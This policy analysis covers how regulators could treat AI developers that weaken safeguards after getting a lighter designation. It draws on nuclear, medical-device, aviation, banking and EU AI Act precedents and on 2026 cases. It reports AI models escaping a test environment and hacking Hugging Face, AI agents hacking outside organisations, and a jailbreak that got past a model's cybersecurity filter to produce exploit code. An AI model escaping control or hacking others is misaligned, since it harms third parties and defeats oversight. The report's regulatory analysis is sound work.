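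Unlike California, New York bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information in it materially changes. The Act lists only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, so at present a change of owner would require a renewal and a weaker biology filter would not. But the statement must contain "all the information required by the office" in the state's Department of Financial Services that administers the Act. If that office asked for each model's main safeguards, a material change to them would require a new filing. This would be a broad use of the provision, and a developer might challenge it. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office had opened registration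 by mid-November.

According to BillTrack50's *IL SB0315*, Illinois also requires a transparency report before a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and an annual audit by an independent third party. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the law's starting date, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later. An audit could find that a company had wrongly treated a change as insubstantial, though perhaps many months after the change.

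*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, after two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. That request concerns an earlier stage than safeguard rollback. The recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) are more relevant. They would have the state set minimum standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, which could catch a filter that became weaker after release. Both the request and the recommendations are still proposals. Two laws that Governor Newsom signed in 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with the organisations that assess and audit AI models.

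### How nuclear plants sort their changes

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has decades of experience in deciding which changes to a reactor must be reported to it or approved first. A reactor can run for more than 40 years, and its operator changes pumps, procedures and software throughout. President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules in May 2025, but two long-standing rules are still useful models. Neither involves a lighter designation, because the plants stay fully licensed.

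The first rule, 10 CFR 50.59, lets an operator change the plant as described in its safety analysis report without the NRC's approval, provided that the change does not alter the technical specifications in the licence and passes eight tests. The operator needs a licence amendment if the change would:

1. more than minimally increase how often an accident in the report is expected to happen;
2. more than minimally increase the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions;
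3. more than minimally increase the consequences of such an accident;
4. more than minimally increase the consequences of such a malfunction;
5. make possible an accident of a type not yet evaluated;
6. make possible a malfunction with a result not yet evaluated;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
8. depart from the method of evaluation that the report used to show that the plant was safe.

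The operator applies these tests itself, much as an AI developer in California decides whether a modification is substantial, but the NRC wrote the tests. The operator must also put its reasons in writing, keep them until the licence ends, and send the NRC a summary of its changes at least every 24 months, so an inspector can check old decisions.

Most of the tests carry over to AI fairly easily. A regulator could ask whether a change would noticeably increase the filter's miss rate on any dangerous subject, make a missed answer more useful to an attacker, or open a route to the model that nobody has assessed. The eighth test is easy to overlook. A developer could make a weaker filter look as good as the old one by switching to easier test requests, so changes to how the filter is tested should need approval too.

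The words "more than minimal" date from 1999. Under the earlier wording, the NRC had come to treat any increase in risk as a reason for prior review, so it had to review changes of little importance. Under industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed, an increase in a calculated radiation dose now counts as minimal if it is no more than a tenth of the gap between the current dose and the regulatory limit and meets other conditions.

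Minimal changes can add up. Suppose a filter misses 0.5% of harmful requests when the developer receives a lighter designation, and the limit is 1.5%. If each change may use up a tenth of the remaining gap, the first can raise the miss rate to 0.6% and the second to 0.69%. After ten such changes the filter misses 1.15%, more than twice as much as at the start. The nuclear rule allows this kind of buildup because it compares each change with the safety analysis report as updated by earlier changes. An AI regulator would avoid it by comparing each new filter with the one in place at designation, and could require approval once the total change is material.

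Self-assessment can also fail on a single large change. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant, relying largely on 50.59, and in January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked. Inspectors then found unexpected wear in thousands of tubes, and the company permanently closed the plant in 2013. The NRC's inspector general reported in 2014 that the agency had missed an opportunity during a 2009 inspection to spot weaknesses in the company's evaluation. A full review might also have missed the design fault, but the case suggests that a regulator should check some evaluations soon after receiving them, especially those for the largest changes.

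The second rule, 10 CFR 50.54(p), covers plans for protecting a plant against attackers, including its physical security, guard training and cybersecurity plans. The operator needs the NRC's approval before making a change that would decrease a plan's effectiveness. It may make any other change without approval, but must report it within two months and keep records of it for three years.

This rule is probably the best nuclear model for AI safeguards, because it concerns protection against people who are trying to get through. Unlike 50.59, it does not allow even a minimal decrease. It also raises the question of trade-offs, since an operator might want fewer guards and more cameras, just as an AI developer might want a looser filter and closer monitoring of accounts. The developer might be right that the combination is just as safe, but it has an interest in thinking so. The regulator should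 therefore treat such a trade as a loosening until it has seen the evidence.

### How medical devices change after approval

The FDA's strictest rules apply to class III devices, which have no lighter designation to lose. After a device is approved, its manufacturer generally has to get FDA approval of a supplement before making a change that affects safety or effectiveness. The standard review period is 180 days for a significant change to the design or software. The manufacturer can make other changes without prior approval and mention them in a periodic report.

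There are two faster routes. For some changes to manufacturing methods, the manufacturer sends the FDA a notice and can sell the changed device after 30 days unless the FDA says the notice is inadequate. For certain changes that make a device safer and reflect newly acquired information, the manufacturer can go ahead once the FDA has acknowledged receiving the supplement, without waiting for approval. Examples are adding or strengthening a warning, deleting an unsupported claim about what the device can treat, and adding a quality test in the factory.

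A manufacturer that redesigns a component to make it safer usually cannot use the faster route for safety improvements, presumably because a redesign can have unexpected effects, while a stronger warning rarely does. The FDA still reviews supplements filed through this route, so it can object after the change is made.

Class II devices are closer to the subject, because the FDA sometimes moves a device from class III to class II based on special controls. The manufacturer of such a device often needs a new clearance before making a change that "could significantly affect" safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer itself decides whether a change needs clearance, and records its reasons if it decides that none is needed.

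The FDA's rules for AI devices are the most useful for classifiers. A manufacturer may want to retrain its software every few months, and a new supplement each time would be slow. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer describes future changes in advance. It can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA recommended that a plan have three parts:

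- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests the new version must pass and the way users will receive it;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they affect one another.

For example, the maker of software that looks for tumours in scans could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The maker would promise to release the new version only if it finds at least as many tumours as the approved version on a fixed set of scans. The maker could not use the plan to extend the software to diagnosing a different disease.

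An AI developer could have a similar plan for its biology classifier. The plan might allow retraining at any time if the list of blocked subjects stays the same and an independent tester has passed the new version on all three subjects before release. But attackers learn to evade a filter, while tumours don't learn to hide from the software, so the plan would need the same fresh test requests and expiry date as a binding condition does.

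### Tightening and loosening

The rules for nuclear security and medical devices both make it easier to strengthen a protection than to weaken it. This seems right for AI too, mainly because loosening a filter too much may let someone get instructions for a weapon, which the developer cannot take back. If the developer makes the filter too strict, doctors and students get worse answers, but only until it corrects the mistake.

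A simple calculation shows when it makes sense to wait for approval. Let *q* be the chance that a proposed change is seriously harmful, *h* the harm it would do before anyone noticed, and *s* the share of harmful changes that a review would catch. Let *b* be the daily benefit of the change to ordinary users and *d* the number of days the review takes. The review is worth the delay when:

*s* × *q* × *h* > *b* × *d*

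If a looser filter is worth $100,000 a day to users, a ten-day review costs them $1 million. If a bad change would do $500 million in damage and the review catches half of all bad changes, the review is worthwhile when the chance of a bad change is above 0.4%. The same review done in two days would be worthwhile above 0.08%, so a faster regulator can justify reviewing more changes.

When a filter has a known jailbreak, however, the developer should repair it at once and report the change afterwards. Waiting for approval is less safe as well as less convenient, because attackers can use the jailbreak while the regulator deliberates.

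If a developer needs approval to loosen any safeguard, it may hesitate to tighten one as a precaution, for example by making its filter stricter after hearing a rumour of a jailbreak. The regulator can avoid this by judging changes against the safeguards in place on the date of designation. The developer could then return without approval to the version the regulator relied on, unless someone had since found a serious weakness in it.

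It can also be hard to tell whether a change tightens or loosens a safeguard. A retrained classifier might catch more requests about viruses and fewer about toxins. The regulator should treat such a change as a loosening if the classifier is less strict on any subject for which the regulator relied on it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Even a change made to solve a safety problem can be dangerous. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down to improve handling. Engineers extended MCAS to more situations because the plane did not handle as required at low speed. The extended software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

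The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) Aircraft Evaluation Group decided how much extra training pilots of the older 737 would need to fly the 737 MAX. Boeing wanted no more than "Level B" training, which pilots could complete on a computer, without time in a flight simulator. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training.

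Level B resembled a lighter designation because it required fewer training duties based on what the FAA group believed about the aircraft. But those duties fell mostly on airlines, and the aircraft still needed certification.

The US Department of Justice set out what happened in a statement of facts in January 2021, which Boeing admitted was accurate:

- In 2015, Boeing told the training group that MCAS would operate only in a sharp, high-speed turn that an airline pilot would hardly ever fly.
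- In 2016, Boeing expanded MCAS to cover nearly the aircraft's whole speed range, including the low speeds of takeoff and landing. It told the FAA officials responsible for airworthiness, but not the training group.
- In August 2016, the training group provisionally decided on Level B.
- In November 2016, two of Boeing's technical pilots, who dealt with the training group, learned about the expansion. One of them remarked in a message that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. They did not correct what the group had been told.
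- In July 2017, the group published its final report, which required Level B training and did not mention MCAS. Airlines' manuals and training materials also left it out.

A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Faulty sensor readings had triggered MCAS on both flights. The training group learned about the expansion only after the first crash. When the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, it required pilots to train in a simulator.

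Boeing expanded MCAS before the training group made even its provisional decision, so the case does not quite fit the definition of a rollback. The group relied on an outdated description, and a duty that covered only changes made after the decision would have missed this. Paragraph 42 of the EU guidelines is better here because it also applies when a decision turns out to be based on incorrect information. An applicant for a lighter designation should have to correct its application while the regulator is still considering it.

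A designation should also name the office to which the developer has to report, and telling another official should not count. One part of the FAA knew about the expansion, but the part that needed to know did not. Similarly, an AI developer could tell a government's cybersecurity experts about a new tool without the office that had classified the model ever hearing about it.

Better reporting might not have prevented the crashes. The airworthiness officials knew that Boeing had expanded MCAS and still certified the aircraft. MCAS also had a technical fault, because it relied on a single sensor at a time. But the training group could have asked for simulator training or a description of MCAS in the manuals, and either might have helped the pilots.

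In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines, and the government agreed to drop a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States if Boeing complied with the agreement for three years. A jury acquitted one of the two technical pilots in 2022. In May 2024, the Justice Department said that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal in December 2024. The department and Boeing reached another agreement in 2025, without a guilty plea, and that November the judge granted the government's request to dismiss the case, despite objections from victims' families. Even though Boeing had admitted the facts, prosecution was a slow and uncertain way to enforce a duty of disclosure, so a regulator would do better to make the lighter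 status depend on disclosure.

### Sorting six changes

Suppose a regulator gave a model a lighter designation because the developer had five safeguards: a biology filter with a tested miss rate, a list of blocked subjects, a limit of 50 vetted organisations with access to a less filtered version, storage of conversations for 30 days, and private weights. The table sorts six changes the developer might want to make.

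| Change | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block a newly discovered jailbreak | Free to make, with a log entry | Delay would leave the gap open |
| Admit a 31st organisation that meets the agreed standard | Free to make, with a log entry | The regulator already allowed for up to 50 |
| Retrain the classifier to block fewer harmless questions, with the same blocked subjects | Report before release, with the tester's results | It is a recalibration only if the miss rate holds |
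| Let the public ask about a subject that used to be blocked | Approve first | It removes a protection the regulator relied on |
| Stop storing conversations for some customers | Approve first | The developer could no longer look back for patterns of misuse |
| Publish the weights | Approve first | The developer cannot undo it |

Retraining a classifier is the hardest change to categorize. Anthropic's August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology classifier was roughly this kind of change, though it did not involve a lighter designation. Such a change would need only a report if an independent tester had found that the new version missed no more harmful requests than the old one. Without that test, the regulator would have only the developer's assurance, so the change should wait for approval.

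Similar changes can need different treatment depending on what the regulator relied on. Admitting a 51st organisation would need approval, even though admitting the 31st did not. Switching to a stronger fallback model would also need approval if the designation had named the old one because it was weak. If the designation had not done so, reporting the switch would probably be enough, provided the new model has no dangerous biological capabilities.

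If a developer is unsure which treatment applies, the regulator could offer to answer within, say, three working days. The stricter treatment would apply until the regulator answered. This would stop the developer from resolving every doubt in its own favour, but a slow regulator could hold up harmless changes.

### Whether filters change too often for review

Developers could object that this system is unworkable because an AI company can adjust its filters every day, while a nuclear plant might replace its steam generators once in its life. If each adjustment needed a review, the company would either stop improving its filters or overwhelm the regulator with paperwork, and both outcomes would help attackers.

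This is a good argument against requiring approval for every change, but a much weaker one against requiring it only for changes that loosen safeguards. In a hypothetical year, a developer might make 300 safeguard changes, of which 240 are repairs or make the filter stricter, 50 are retrainings within an approved plan, and ten loosen something the regulator relied on. The regulator would then have to decide on only ten applications that year.

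Testing need not take long either. The sample condition uses 3,000 harmful requests, which the tester could run in 50 minutes at one request per second. A computer can count the misses. Writing good test requests takes longer, but the tester can do that before the developer has a new version ready. Experts would also need longer to judge whether a newly allowed subject is dangerous, but developers presumably allow new subjects less often than they adjust thresholds.

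The main weakness in this answer is that the developer sorts the changes and might label a loosening as a repair, by mistake or on purpose. Suppose that six of the 290 changes it makes without approval are really loosenings. If the regulator inspects 30 of the 290 at random, it has about a 48% chance of picking at least one of the six, rising to about 75% if it inspects 60. It could do better by focusing on changes that were followed by a sharp drop in blocked requests, although this might miss a small but dangerous loosening.

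Some filters may change in ways that leave nobody able to tell whether they have become weaker. A developer might retrain a classifier automatically every night on the previous day's conversations, or run several versions at once on different groups of users to compare them. It could still have every version tested before release and record which users received which. But if the developer cannot tell whether a new version is weaker than the one before, the regulator cannot either, and the regulator should not reduce the model's duties because of that filter.

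## Revoking the lighter designation and redesignating the model

When a regulator discovers that a developer has weakened a safeguard, it has to decide which duties the developer now has and whether people can keep using the model in the meantime. It can take four kinds of action:

- *Suspension* pauses the lighter designation, or the affected part of the product, while the regulator investigates.
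- *Revocation* withdraws the lighter designation.
- *Redesignation* places the model in the heavier class, with the duties that follow.
- *Market withdrawal* stops the developer from offering the model at all.

Revocation should lead straight to redesignation, and it will if the heavier class is the default. In the EU, for example, a model above the compute threshold becomes a systemic-risk model as soon as the Commission reverses its acceptance of the provider's arguments. If the regulator instead had to prove that the model was dangerous, the developer could spend months under neither the old conditions nor the heavier duties.

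Redesignating the model does not restore its filter, however. The EU's code of practice (Samwald et al.) treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of a systemic-risk model. A developer placed in the heavier class might need four weeks to finish testing, while users kept getting answers through the weakened filter. The regulator should therefore be able to order the developer to restore the old filter or block the subject on the first day, and decide the model's class afterwards.

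Market withdrawal is much blunter. Withdrawing a general-purpose model because its biology filter is weak also takes it away from people who use it for translation or accounting and have done nothing wrong. Withdrawal makes sense only if the developer cannot or will not contain the danger more narrowly.

### Notice and a chance to comply

Before revoking a licence, a US federal agency must usually give the holder written notice of the facts that may justify revocation and an opportunity to "demonstrate or achieve compliance" (5 U.S.C. § 558(c), part of the Administrative Procedure Act). The Act's definition of a licence includes a statutory exemption or "other form of permission", so a lighter designation from a federal agency would probably count.

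The agency can skip these steps if the violation was wilful, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. It could start proceedings at once if a manager knowingly loosened the filter to win customers, because that violation is wilful. If an engineer switched the filter off by accident, the developer would normally get a chance to fix the problem first. In either case, the agency could probably rely on the safety exception if the filter is letting through questions about weapons.

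Giving the developer a chance to respond is useful because tests can be wrong, so the regulator has a reason not to use the safety exception every time. Under the sample condition for a biology classifier, even an adequate filter would occasionally fail its first test by chance. The statute sets no minimum period for complying, so the regulator could lawfully give the developer two days to restore the filter.

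The same section makes expiry dates less effective. If a licence holder applies for renewal on time, a licence for a continuing activity does not expire until the agency has decided on the application. A one-year lighter designation could last three years if the agency was slow. To prevent this, Congress would have to say expressly in a new AI law that the designation ends on a fixed date even if a renewal application is pending.

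In the EU, Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles everyone to a hearing before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would adversely affect them. The European Commission adopted procedures for AI fines in July 2026. It must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, and the provider can then ask to see the file. These procedures cover evaluations and fines but not classification, so for each redesignation the Commission would have to set a timetable that respected the Charter.

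The July rules also let the Commission order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and it sees a prima facie infringement of the AI Act. That second condition could make the power hard to use after a rollback. If no law or condition required the developer to keep its filter, loosening it would not be an infringement, even if the result was dangerous.

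Article 94 of the AI Act borrows a more flexible approach from EU product law. A provider normally gets at least 10 working days to comment before an authority takes a measure against it. If the matter is too urgent, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Acting first seems right when a weapons filter has been weakened, since a developer can recover from a mistaken week-long suspension.

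### How the EU can redesignate a model

Under Article 52(4) of the AI Act, the Commission can put a model in the systemic-risk class on its own initiative, or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of independent experts. Under Article 51, a model can qualify without passing the compute threshold if it has "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models, judged by criteria in an annex to the Act. The European Commission's *Recital 111* gives examples of these criteria, including the tools the model can use and how many business and end users it has. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

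A developer can therefore make its model more likely to be placed in the heavier class by widening access. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold, and offers it to 200 vetted laboratories. If the company later opens the model to 12,000 European businesses, the Commission could take that reach into account and designate it. This would resemble redesignation after a safeguard rollback, except that the model started outside the heavier class because of its training compute rather than its restricted release. Reach is only one criterion in an overall assessment, so passing 10,000 users does not guarantee designation.

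A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation made under Article 52(4), but only six months or more after the designation. Under Article 52(5), the request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months from that decision before asking again. The Commission has no deadline for answering and does not have to carry out a reassessment.

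A waiting period before redesignation would be useful in a law that did grant lighter designations for safeguards. Without one, a developer caught loosening its filter could tighten it again and return to the lighter class within a week. Six months in the heavier class would be a substantial penalty. But a developer that lost its status because of a faulty test should not have to wait, so the law would need a separate appeal for errors in the revocation.

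As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any decision to designate a model under Article 52(4), to accept a provider's arguments for leaving the systemic-risk class, or to reverse such an acceptance. It may have had little need to designate models itself, because the compute threshold already covers most of the advanced ones. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) also reported in February that the Commission had given low priority to new rules on the criteria for designation. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, so a redesignation should eventually become public.

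The Commission has instead started by asking questions. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August, with extra questions for those with systemic-risk models. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and how they had changed their safety practices in response. These inquiries concern loss of control over models, not classification or relaxed filters.

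The Commission could go further and request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists this power, but calls technical dialogue with companies the Commission's "first tool of choice". KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reported that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly mentioned recall on 11 September and said the Commission would use such measures "in extreme cases and where necessary". Several civil society groups have since urged EU leaders to ensure that the Commission follows up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

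### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's code of practice allows a form of lighter treatment that depends partly on safeguards. A company that has signed the code may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than another model, called the safe reference model, for a particular risk such as biological weapons. It can then skip or reduce parts of the risk assessment, including evaluation by independent outside experts. The model stays in the systemic-risk class and the company makes the judgement itself, so this is not a lighter designation.

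The reference model must either have been on the market before the code's safety chapter appeared or have completed a full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The company must also know it well, and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to pass three comparisons with it:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
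2. The new model scores no higher on relevant capability benchmarks, apart from small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
3. No known difference between the models, including in their safety mitigations, would materially raise the risk.

If two models are equally capable but the new one has a much weaker biology filter, the company can't call it similarly safe. A company that loosened the filter after claiming the lighter designation should therefore lose the exemption.

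The code allows a transition period if the reference model loses its standing. If a company uses model A as the reference for models B and C and then discovers that A's biological risks are unacceptable, it has six months to find another suitable reference for B and C or complete the assessments it skipped. But B and C may pose the same risks, and six months is about three times as long as Anthropic used Fable 5's first biology classifier.

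Samwald and colleagues do not offer the same six months to a company that weakens B's own safeguards. A law on lighter designations could likewise give a developer time when the problem lies in another model, but not when the developer has loosened its own model's filter. Even when the reference model is faulty, the regulator should be able to require temporary protection while the company repeats its tests.

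### A cure period for banks

US banking law has a more complete procedure for a company that no longer meets the conditions of its status. A company that owns banks can become a *financial holding company*, which lets it enter businesses such as underwriting insurance, as long as the company and its banks stay well capitalised and well managed. This status is similar to a lighter designation but not the same, because it gives the company wider permissions rather than fewer duties.

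Section 1843(m) of title 12 of the US Code sets out what happens if the company falls below the standard:

1. The Federal Reserve notifies the company and describes the problem.
2. The company has 45 days to sign an agreement to correct it.
3. Until it does correct the problem, the Federal Reserve may limit what the company and its affiliates do.
4. If the problem remains after 180 days, the Federal Reserve may require the company to give up control of its banks. The company can choose to stop the extra activities instead.

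The Federal Reserve's regulations also automatically require the company to get approval before it starts or buys another business of the kind its status would normally allow. This restriction applies for as long as the problem lasts.

This freeze on expansion would suit AI well. A developer whose biology filter had failed could keep serving its existing customers with the old filter restored, but could not add vetted organisations or new tools. Most users would notice nothing, while the developer would have a strong commercial reason to fix the problem quickly. The developer would also face the same final choice of meeting the conditions again or accepting the duties of the heavier class.

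The timetable would not suit AI developers, because a bank may take months to repair a capital shortage, while a developer can often restore a filter in a day. The Federal Reserve can also extend both deadlines, and it generally keeps the agreements confidential, so outsiders cannot easily judge how strict it is. An AI regulator should at least disclose when a developer is in a cure period, because hospitals and other customers may want to take precautions.

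### The June 2026 controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 is the closest AI case to an emergency suspension. The government acted because researchers had found a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had not loosened them, so the case resembles erosion more than rollback. Fable 5 also had no lighter designation to revoke.

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations to test the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June.

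Amazon researchers then reported a way to prompt Fable 5 past its cybersecurity safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and in one case produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

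On 26 June, Lutnick partly relented. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* describes a second letter that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to revisit the licence requirements if circumstances changed. Fable 5 remained under the controls.

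Lutnick had thus cleared the version with fewer safeguards before the one with more, perhaps because the government could choose who would use Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. The letter resembled a lighter designation granted because access was restricted. As far as Axios reported, it did not list the changes that would lead the government to restore the licence requirement, so Anthropic could not easily tell what it had to keep in place.

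Meanwhile, Anthropic trained its new classifier to block Amazon's technique. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after almost three weeks offline. At that point Mythos 5 was back only for some US organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners.

#### Anthropic's account

Anthropic argued that the weakness was minor. It found that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic said that if regulators recalled a model whenever someone found a narrow jailbreak, they would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer.

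Anthropic also objected to the procedure. The government's letter contained no specific details of the security concern, and the company said it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a transparent and fair statutory process with a technical basis.

These arguments are somewhat persuasive, particularly the comparison with other models. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a large commercial interest in the result. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic described their view accurately, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified shutting the model down, unless officials expected even very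 good safeguards to fail against a foreign intelligence service.

#### The government's account

In his letter, Lutnick gave a broader reason than the jailbreak, writing that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The administration also said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns, according to Axios.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he denied that the order had resulted from a phone call and said the government had evaluated the risks of spreading the model. He referred questions about the analysis to CAISI. He also said the bureau could send such a letter without the review by other departments that normally precedes a decision on an export licence.

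The government does not appear to have published an assessment that others could compare with Anthropic's tests. It may have had secret intelligence about who was trying to use the models, and a government should be able to act on it. But the rapid reversal suggests a narrower measure might have been enough. Anthropic could perhaps have sent all cybersecurity requests to a weaker model while it trained the classifier. That would not have stopped every disguised request, but it would have kept the rest of Fable 5 available.

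#### The critics

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Export control specialists told Reuters that the department might lack the legal authority to impose them, because people use AI models remotely and the regulations do not cover remote access. One said the department had never used this power before, which comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

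Members of Congress from both parties questioned the approach. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation would not necessarily make the country safer.

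Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the effect on allies. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it days later. The ban on foreign access also excluded foreign safety institutes, which could have helped assess how serious the weakness was. A suspension should let testers keep access even when everyone else loses it.

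Section 558(c) would not have helped Anthropic, which had no licence to lose. The 2018 export law also exempts decisions made under it from that section and from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review. A law on lighter designations should include its own time-limited emergency power, so that the regulator has less reason to use export controls instead.

#### What Anthropic promised

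When the controls ended, Anthropic announced four commitments to the government:

- It would give designated officials early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, so that they could test both before release.
- It would quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response.
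- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work towards a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

Early testing and quick reports would help officials detect weaknesses, but Anthropic did not promise to keep any filter at a particular strength or to ask before relaxing one. Less than six weeks later, it narrowed Fable 5's biology filter, and none of the four published commitments clearly required it to tell the government first. Officials had shown they could respond to a weak safeguard, but had obtained little to stop a later rollback.

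### Inspecting past offenders more often

A regulator can respond to a first violation by inspecting the company more often instead of taking its product off the market. *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (Harrington, 1988) offers a model to explain why many US companies obeyed pollution rules although inspectors visited rarely and fines were small. In the model, the regulator puts companies into two groups and inspects one much more often. It moves a company caught breaking the rules in the lightly inspected group to the heavily inspected one, and may move it back if inspectors later find it complying.

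Suppose an AI developer saves 10 every quarter by loosening a safeguard, and the law limits the fine to 15. The regulator inspects 10% of developers in the light group each quarter and 50% in the heavy group. The expected fine is 1.5 in the light group and 7.5 in the heavy group. Both are less than 10, so a developer that looked only at the current quarter would never keep its safeguard. But if one clean inspection is enough to leave the heavy group, the long-run costs are as follows:

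| Developer's strategy | Share of time in the heavy group | Average cost per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Always loosen | 100%, once caught | 7.5 |
| Loosen in the light group, comply in the heavy group | 17% | 2.9 |
| Always comply | None | 10 |

The developer does best by complying only in the heavy group. It spends ten quarters in the light group on average, at a cost of 1.5 each, and then two in the heavy group, at a cost of 10 each. This adds up to 35 over 12 quarters. The developer pays 10 to avoid an expected fine of 7.5 because a clean inspection also lets it return to the light group, where it can loosen the safeguard again.

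This is a gain for a regulator that can't raise fines, but the safeguard is in place for only two quarters out of 12, and the developer would loosen it in the lighter class. Harrington's groups differ in inspections and fines, but an AI developer in a heavier class would also have additional duties. If a stay there lasted ten quarters on average and the duties cost an extra 8.5 per quarter, the developer's strategy of loosening when it can would cost as much as always complying. With stays of only two quarters, the duties would have to cost 42.5 per quarter. A minimum period in the heavier class, like the six months in Article 52(5), can therefore provide much of the deterrence of a large fine.

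These averages give next year's costs the same weight as today's. A developer that urgently needs money, or expects to replace the model within six months, would care less about losing the lighter designation later. The regulator should therefore keep a record of conduct for each developer as well as each model, so that a developer can't start with a clean record at every release.

US air-pollution enforcement provides evidence that escalation can work. The EPA labels some serious and repeat offenders "high priority violators", and they face more scrutiny and larger fines. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) used data on plants' investments and regulators' actions to estimate how costly fines and the label were to plants. In a simulation without escalation but with the same total fines, damage from pollution rose by 164%.

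This result comes from a simulation, so it depends on how accurately the simulation describes the decisions of plants and regulators. It also concerns plants that move into a worse category after violations, not plants that lose a lighter designation. The bigger difference is that a regulator can tolerate a first offence in which a plant emits somewhat too much for a few months, while a single answer about a weapon might do enormous damage. Escalation therefore seems best for missed reports, small declines in a filter's performance and similar failures. If a developer deliberately removes a weapons filter, the regulator should revoke the lighter designation the first time.

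### Whether regulators would use the power

A common objection to revocation is that regulators will not use it once many people depend on the product. Hospitals might have built a model into their records systems, and thousands of companies might use it to write software. Officials would have to weigh disruption that is sure to happen against a harm that may never happen. Knowing this, the developer could loosen its filter without much fear of revocation.

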